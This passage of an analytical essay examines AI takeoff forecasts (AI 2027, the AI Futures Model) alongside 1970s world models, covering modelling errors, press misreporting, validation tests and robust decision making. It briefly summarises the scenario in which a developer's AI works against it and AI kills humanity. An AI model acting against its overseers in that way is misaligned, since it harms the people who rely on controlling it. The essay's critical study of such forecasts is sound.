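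titotal tried to reproduce the curve and could not. The simulations projected horizons at 80 percent success, while later versions of the graph showed horizons at 50 percent. The caption described each doubling as 15 percent easier than the last, but the program used 10 percent. In the program's formula, that difference alone would bring the infinite horizon forward from 45 months to 30. Even the caption did not match the drawing. In the original version, going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half and going from 16 to 30 seconds took about a year, which is a drop of a third.

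The measurements had problems too. The first version gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 30 minutes, when METR's figure was 15, and it left out the two oldest systems, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The forecasters told titotal that those systems' horizons were too short to be meaningful. He replied that if GPT-3.5's 8 seconds were meaningful, GPT-3's 2 seconds should be too, and that the curve fitted worse with the old systems included.

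Lifland confirmed that the forecasting model had not generated the curve, which was only meant to give a rough idea of it. He then plotted the published curve next to actual simulations that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the story. After seeing the result, he agreed that the published curve did not represent the model.

This graph caused confusion because people began testing it instead of treating it as an approximate illustration, which would have been harmless. When a new AI system landed near the curve, the forecast seemed to have passed a test. But the simulations had not produced the curve, so the result was little evidence of whether they were accurate. A range of simulated paths would have been harder to share, but also harder to misuse in this way.

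Outsiders could at least discover the mistake, because the team had published its code and answered questions about it. Within months of the scenario's release, titotal published his critique. *The Limits to Growth* came out in 1972, and its equations were still not available to readers months later.

### How a most likely year became a doomsday

Coverage of the revised forecasts of December 2025 shows how newspapers can drop a forecaster's caveats. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) ran under the line "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* used the phrase "doom timeline". The Guardian's report, which the Irish Examiner also carried, said Kokotajlo was rolling back his timeline for AI doom, but explained further down that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that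 some of his colleagues had expected a later date.

*AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), a report by the business magazine Inc, was the least cautious of all. Its first sentence claims that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the story, AI comes close to automating all coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence that December. Humanity dies out in only one of the two endings, in 2030. When the story was published, many of its authors thought AI systems with the wrong goals had a roughly 50 percent chance of killing everyone.

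Three weeks after the eWeek report, the AI Futures Project responded on its blog with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The group objected that it had never been confident of 2027. It also pointed out that several newspapers had compared two different statistics, the most likely year in the old forecast and the median in the new one.

A forecaster's most likely year and her median year can be far apart. Suppose she gives 2027 a 15 percent chance, more than any other year, and spreads the rest over later years so that the total reaches 50 percent only in 2030. Her most likely year is 2027 and her median is 2030. A journalist who quotes her most likely year now and her median a year later will report a three-year delay even if she hasn't changed her mind.

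The third error was that four newspapers reported a prediction based on Lifland's median inputs as Kokotajlo's view. The new model's website opened with that prediction, along with a note identifying the inputs as Lifland's. The headline date of 2034 for superintelligence came from this prediction. On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. It had earlier moved much further in the other direction, from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

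AI Futures Project accepts some of the blame, since it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely years. It added a paragraph on uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, but the title still contained only one year, which Lifland thinks is partly why so many people fixed on that year. He doesn't entirely regret this, because he believes most readers were right to take AI more seriously as something that could happen soon. But using one date in a title to attract attention also makes it easier for the press to treat any other date as a retreat.

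Research on health news also suggests that sources share responsibility for exaggeration with reporters. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared British universities' press releases with the resulting news stories. When a release exaggerated its advice to readers, 58 percent of the stories did too, compared with 17 percent when it didn't. This doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, but the pattern fits *The Limits to Growth*, where the blunt sentences were already in the book.

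The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, could cause similar confusion. It describes how the United States and China could agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) presents it as a proposal to slow research, make AI companies more open and spread power among more of them. The year in this title is a goal, but someone who knows only the two titles could easily conclude that *AI 2027* was wrong by thirteen years.

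### Models that readers can adjust

An interactive model seems a good way to keep people from fixing on a single memorable date, because visitors can change the inputs and watch the date move. In the December 2025 AI Futures Model, changing one input can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder by about two decades, so anyone who tries it will find it hard to believe in one exact year.

But the journalists who covered that model printed the number its interactive website displayed when it opened. The group responded by making Kokotajlo's inputs the default. The number was then attributed to the right person, but the default was still as influential as before. If the site asked visitors to enter their own inputs before it displayed any result, newspapers would have no default to print.

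Being able to adjust a model may also make people trust it more than they should. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' test scores and offered them a statistical model that they knew made mistakes. Participants were much more likely to use the model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly, and they also thought better of it afterwards. Trusting the model was sensible in that experiment because it predicted better than the participants did. Nobody knows whether a model of AI takeoff predicts better than people do, yet moving a slider could create the same feeling of control.

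Sliders also let users change only the inputs that the modeller chose to expose. Brian Hayes, who wrote the American Scientist article, first explored World3 in the early 1990s with software that let him adjust the model's inputs. Twenty years later he still felt he didn't understand it, so he translated the whole program into another programming language line by line. Until then he hadn't seen how much of the model's complexity lay in its auxiliary equations. The exercise did not increase his confidence in World3's predictions.

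His experience suggests that interactive models help most with doubts about a model's numbers and least with doubts about its equations. The AI Futures Model handles doubts about equations better than most, since users can replace its accelerating trend with a steady one. Without such options, users could get hundreds of different dates by changing the settings but would have no way to question the theory behind them.

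### From attention to decisions

Neither project had trouble getting officials' attention. Forrester testified before a congressional committee in the 1970s and, according to American Scientist, recommended less investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. He later wrote, with a student, that the final aim of testing a model is to give other people enough confidence to base policy on it. But in Hayes's view, World3 had still not given them that confidence by 2012.

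The MIT study did change one European politician's programme, but it did not change European policy. In February 1972 Sicco Mansholt, a vice-president of the European Commission who had seen the results before publication, wrote to the Commission's president, citing the study and calling for lower material consumption per person and economic planning to protect the environment. Mansholt became president the following month, but he held the post for only nine months, and the Commission did not adopt his plan.

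In 1976, Hecox saw no significant effort to study long-term global problems, let alone solve them. Yet some early critics had feared that the book would draw attention away from famine and the threat of nuclear war, or leave people feeling helpless. Those who feared it would distract from other problems had overestimated its influence on governments.

The oil crisis makes it hard to credit later policies to the book. In October 1973, nineteen months after the launch, Arab oil producers cut their exports, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within a few months. Governments then had an urgent reason to save energy, whether or not they knew about World3. The shortage resulted from a political decision rather than depletion, so it did not confirm the model, although it must have made warnings about scarcity sound more plausible. Better evidence of the book's influence would be a decision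 made before October 1973, or a record of an official citing the book as a reason.

The best-documented reader of *AI 2027* in government is JD Vance, the American vice-president. In May 2025 the New York Times published Douthat's conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Vance later told Douthat in an interview that he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on", according to the transcript quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*.

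Vance did not name the paper in that remark, and the Irish Examiner reports only that he "appeared to reference" *AI 2027*. Axios states as fact that he read it, and Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance". He almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, so these accounts are probably right that he read it. The claim that millions read it is less certain, because the group's own early figure counted website visits, and many visitors to a long text do not read it.

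It is less clear what Vance took from the scenario. The Irish Examiner places his remark in a discussion of the arms race with China. *se gyges response to ai 2027* argues that readers generally took the scenario as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. In the story, that competition pushes the American company and government to continue despite signs that their AI is working against them. Yet an official who already wanted to stay ahead of China could read about the theft of an American AI system and conclude that the country should move faster. The scenario would then have influenced policy against its authors' aim of slowing the race.

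Officials also have other reasons to think about AI. According to the Irish Examiner, the release of ChatGPT in 2022 had already led many experts to shorten their AI timelines considerably, more than two years before the scenario appeared. Since then, capable new systems and accidents have given governments reasons to act that don't depend on forecasts. A popular scenario may therefore not have caused a law that was passed after it.

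The clearest effect so far may be on people's careers. Lifland believes *AI 2027* brought many newcomers into AI safety and gave them a more definite idea of the danger. He had also hoped other researchers would write rival scenarios of similar quality, and was disappointed by how few did. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told The Independent that he disagrees with the project's timeline but values the discussion it started.

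## How to test such models and use them in decisions

In October 1978 the builders of seven world models met some of their critics at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna. The modellers used different methods, and some had built their models to refute someone else's. Meadows and colleagues edited the discussions into *Groping in the Dark*, which lists what the modellers agreed and disagreed on.

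### Rules from the first decade of world models

The modellers agreed that models of social systems should not be expected to make precise predictions. They still thought rough, conditional conclusions were useful, just as a doctor's warning about smoking is useful even if the doctor can't say when a heart attack will happen. They also agreed that their models were worst at representing social and political forces, which they expected to shape the future most. One explanation was that they had feared their colleagues would ridicule them for trying to model these forces.

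Some 1970s modellers wanted a model to answer one well-defined question, while others wanted it to represent a whole system and serve many uses. The editors held that people can judge a model only against a clear purpose. The AI Futures Model, for example, mainly tracks how far AI can automate AI research. AI Futures Project calls the model's conversion of research ability into general ability very rough, so the model is more useful to someone planning oversight of AI laboratories than to a labour ministry.

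The modellers wanted documentation with enough technical detail for another group to run the model and reproduce every published result, plus an account that a layperson could follow. The few groups that had managed this said it took at least as much work as building the model.

Every model had passed the test of matching historical data, but this impressed almost nobody. Stuart Bremer, who assessed the testing for the conference, thought his colleagues dismissed the test because they had applied it too leniently. He wanted modellers to set the parameters with data from, for example, 1900 to 1940, and then predict 1941 to 1975 without using any data from those years. He doubted that any existing model would do well. In the same kind of test, an exponential curve fitted to METR's time horizons up to 2023 would have underestimated later horizons, because they have grown faster since 2024.

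Bremer also suggested a rule of thumb that three years of successfully reproduced history justify one year of prediction. At the end of 2025, METR's measurements covered systems released over nearly seven years, which would support forecasts to about the spring of 2028. The AI Futures Project uses a more generous rule, that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far, which would support forecasts to late 2032. Neither rule has much evidence behind it, but Lifland's median forecast for full coding automation is mid-2032, near the limit of the more generous rule.

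The conference suggested improving tests by giving the model to an opposing group and appointing a resident critic whom nobody could fire. Modellers could also record every doubt and guess in a notebook and later test each one. They should test policies and assumptions symmetrically, for example by trying slower technical progress as well as faster. Above all, they should check whether small changes in the inputs reverse the advice drawn from the model, which matters more than whether those changes move a curve.

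### What happened to nine policy models

Donella Meadows and Jennifer Robinson found little of this in practice when they examined nine computer models for *The Electronic Oracle* (1985). One model, from the research institute Resources for the Future, divided the American economy into 185 sectors. A run cost $56 in 1972 and took more than a day to interpret. At one run a day, varying each coefficient in just one of its sets of 185 would have taken about six months, and the team did no sensitivity tests. Its scenarios of high and low economic growth both assumed that output per hour would rise by 2.5 percent a year, and differed only in how many hours people worked.

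Across the nine models, Meadows and Robinson found that modellers often tested the effects of more investment and faster progress, but rarely those of less investment or slower progress. The most careful testing was in two doctoral theses. Meadows and Robinson also admitted that a misplaced decimal point, a mistake they had made in a model of about 200 equations, had gone unnoticed for months. It made the curves wobble, and they had easily found a plausible explanation for the wobbles. An outside critic found the error, just as titotal later found one in the speed-up equation of the AI 2027 model.

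Better testing would not have guaranteed better use. In the 185-sector model, economic growth put more pressure on resources and the environment than population growth did. The government commission that had ordered the study was investigating population, and it left this comparison out of its report to the president. The models that clients used roughly as intended addressed narrower questions over shorter periods, and their builders worked closely with the clients. One helped the World Bank compare wells with canal linings in Mexico. Even that model seems to have fallen out of use once its builders left.

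### Forrester and Senge's tests

In 1978 Forrester and his colleague Peter Senge drew up a list of tests for system dynamics models, and they published it in 1980. According to *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, the list has 17 tests in three categories, which cover a model's structure, its behaviour and its implications for policy. The table applies eight of the tests to AI models.

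| Test | What the tester does | What it could catch in an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Compares each equation with what people know about the real process | A formula that makes easy tasks easier to automate because hard tasks have become harder |
| Parameters | Asks what each constant corresponds to outside the model | A fixed 10 percent shortening of every doubling, which nobody has observed |
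| Units | Checks that both sides of an equation use the same units | A working month of 167 hours confused with a calendar month of 730, an error of about two doublings |
| Extreme conditions | Sets inputs to zero or to enormous values | Software research that continues at full speed in a laboratory with no computers for experiments |
| Boundary | Adds something the model leaves out and looks for a changed conclusion | A takeoff that slows down only because AI never improves chip production |
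| Reproduced behaviour | Compares the output with the past | AI tools that appear to have slowed research down before 2025 |
| Family member | Applies the same equations to a similar case | Equations that would also have predicted endless acceleration in chess programs |
| Effects of policy | Compares the model's response to a policy with what happened when someone adopted it | A chip restriction that reduces hardware but prompts no extra work on algorithms |

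The test of extreme conditions would have exposed a gap in the AI 2027 model, in which software research needed labour but no compute for experiments. The run that started from a 15-nanosecond horizon was a test of the same kind, but the modellers could reply that no real system would combine those inputs. So a tester has to choose conditions that are extreme but still possible.

A good match with the past is weaker evidence for a model than direct checks of its equations. *Tests of Model Behavior that can Detect Structural Flaws* warns that such a match can't separate a correct model from one that gives the right behaviour for the wrong reasons. But direct checks are informal and hard to communicate, so the paper favours quantitative tests of behaviour that also reveal something about structure, such as tests under extreme conditions.

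*Some Controversies on Predictive and Non-Predictive Validation Strategies for Dynamic, Socio-Economic Models* (Sommer, 1981) examines the objections of Forrester's group to statistical tests and concludes that modellers should still use these tests as one step among several. Sterman likewise wrote that no responsible modeller would be satisfied with a single test. AI models especially need a mixture of tests, because there are few data to fit them to and people can check many of their equations by reasoning.

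### Varying all the inputs together

Changing one input at a time can miss a result that needs two changes. Take the earlier example of AI that does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Suppose that

> research input = labour^s × experiment compute^(1 − s)

where s is the weight of labour. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1.8 |
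|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| s = 0.8 | 1.02 | 0.84 |

If we start at the top left and change only one input, progress always slows down. It accelerates only if we change both.

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once and divides the variation in the results among them. For each input, a common measure is

> share due to one input = variance of the average results at its different values ÷ variance of all results

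If acceleration scores 1, slowdown scores 0, and the four cases are equally likely, the average score is 0.5 when r is 1.8 and 0 when r is 1.2. These two averages have a variance of 0.0625. The variance of all four scores is 0.1875, so r alone accounts for a third of the variation, and s alone accounts for another third. The remaining third comes from how r and s combine, and can't be found by studying the inputs one at a time.

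The method depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and on any links between them. In the AI Futures Model, the inputs that bring automated coding early tend to speed up what follows. The AI Futures Project reports that research taste alone produces acceleration at least as sharp as in the AI 2027 model in 35 percent of the simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, compared with 17 percent of all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real, because if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated so much compute that takeoff could be extremely fast.

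Analysing a model's inputs cannot replace comparing it with models that use different equations. The world modellers found that the choice of method was among the best predictors of a model's results. American researchers had begun to run rival energy models on similar scenarios, which made the differences easier to trace. Researchers could do the same for AI by giving the Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model the same definition of AGI and the same compute forecast. Any remaining disagreement would come mostly from the equations. Agreement would be less informative, because all three use much the same equation for research.

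### Review and adjustment in AI modelling

AI modellers have adopted several of the practices that participants in the 1978 conference wanted, including open code, adjustable inputs, payments for finding mistakes and, for GATE, published outside reviews.

AI Futures Project also shows how far its forecasters' own estimates differ from their model's. Lifland moved the model's December 2025 median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, which made the expected wait about a third longer, and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

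Lifland's two main reasons for the adjustment were unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Someone who knows about training data can model the shortage and replace that part of the adjustment with a better estimate, but unknown mistakes can't be modeled this way. Lifland relied on his similar adjustment to the previous model, but that was a single case, and the evidence of November 2026 cast doubt on it.

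Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides, which is the more natural response when the direction of the model's errors is unknown. Lifland has a reason to move the median if he believes such models tend to leave out obstacles. But he adjusted takeoff in the opposite direction, raising the probability of superintelligence within three years of full coding automation from 43 to 60 percent, largely because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

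Publishing both the model's figure and Lifland's adjusted one, rather than only a final date, lets others score the model and the forecaster separately. If the adjusted forecasts do better over many predictions, his judgement is improving them. If they do worse, he should trust the model more.

### Whether to act on a flawed model

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the AI 2027 timelines model as the least bad one available. They argued that it set out their reasoning where others could correct it, and they challenged critics to build something better. The argument about correction has held up well, since critics did find errors and the forecasts changed. The defence is weaker as a claim about accuracy, because the least bad model may still predict no better than a simple rule. Critics can also show that an equation is wrong without offering a replacement.

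A simple rule is a useful comparison for a detailed model. Suppose the automated coder has a constant 10 percent chance of arriving in each year from the end of 2025. The median is then mid-2032, the same as Lifland's. The rule's 10th and 90th percentiles are late 2026 and late 2047, while his are mid-2027 and 2085. Someone has to choose the 10 percent, so the rule is no more objective than the model. But a detailed model should influence decisions only if it predicts better than rules like this one.

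Openness also requires telling readers how much of a forecast is judgement. Lifland considered adding a prominent warning that the timelines forecast relied on many estimated inputs, but hesitated because he feared that some readers would then think the forecast useless. The fear is understandable, but a forecaster who wants people to correct his guesses has to make clear which numbers are guesses.

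titotal objected to people basing life decisions on such models. He recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and warned against actions that would do great damage if the forecast were wrong. This is sensible advice for anyone about to spend their savings because of a date in a story. It gives less help to an official who must decide this year whether to pay for an inspection agency. To call a plan robust, she still needs some idea of what could happen.

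A writer who works on AI governance accepted most of titotal's technical criticism but replied that inaction is also a bet. The writer argued that most people do too little about AI, and that a few years of lower savings or a career change is a reasonable hedge. The writer also doubted that robust plans always exist. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state politics at once, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build up expertise first, and doing half of each could be a poor choice in either case.

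The reply is right about inaction, but it supports acting on a possibility more than acting on a particular model. Suppose that a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L if takeoff comes early. It is worth taking if

> probability of early takeoff > C ÷ L

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 5 percent, so forecasters who put it at 10 and 40 percent should both take it, without having to settle whose model is better. If the precaution costs $5 million, the threshold rises to 25 percent and only the second forecaster should take it. A flaw in one of their models could then lead to a dangerous decision, whereas at the lower cost it would be harmless.

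### Choosing a policy without an agreed forecast

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method for such cases, called robust decision making, at RAND, an American research organisation, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts begin with possible policies instead of a best forecast. They run each policy through many futures, varying the inputs and, where they can, the equations. Then they look for the futures in which a policy fails badly, change the policy to deal with them, and repeat the process.

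They often compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy would have done in the same future. The losses in this table are invented, and higher numbers are worse. Under one policy, a government limits the training of AI systems now. Under the other, it builds up inspection and legal powers, and imposes limits only if measurements pass an agreed level.

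| Policy | Loss if takeoff is early | Loss if takeoff is late | Loss if there is no takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit training now | 30 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Prepare, then limit if needed | 45 | 20 | 10 | 15 |

Immediate limits do better than preparing if takeoff is early, but the largest regret from preparing is only half as big. The government can prefer preparing without agreeing on when takeoff will come, provided it accepts the losses in the table.

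The 45 is the most doubtful number because it assumes that inspectors notice an early takeoff in time. If they often miss it and the loss is 90 instead, preparing has a largest regret of 60, and immediate limits look safer. The two policies tie when the loss is 60. With a loss of 90, a government that wants the lowest average loss should limit training now only if it thinks the probability of early takeoff is above one third. Its choice then depends on the forecasts that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

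Analysts also can't use the method to decide how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a guaranteed loss, or whose losses to count. They can test only the futures and policies they have thought of.

A policy that relies on a warning must also allow for the time that measurement takes. METR's examination at Anthropic took eleven weeks. In that time, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.4 if it is increasing fivefold a year, and 2.6 if it is increasing a hundredfold a year. Inspectors would have to set the trigger below the dangerous level by at least that factor, and lower still if the government needs time to act on their report.
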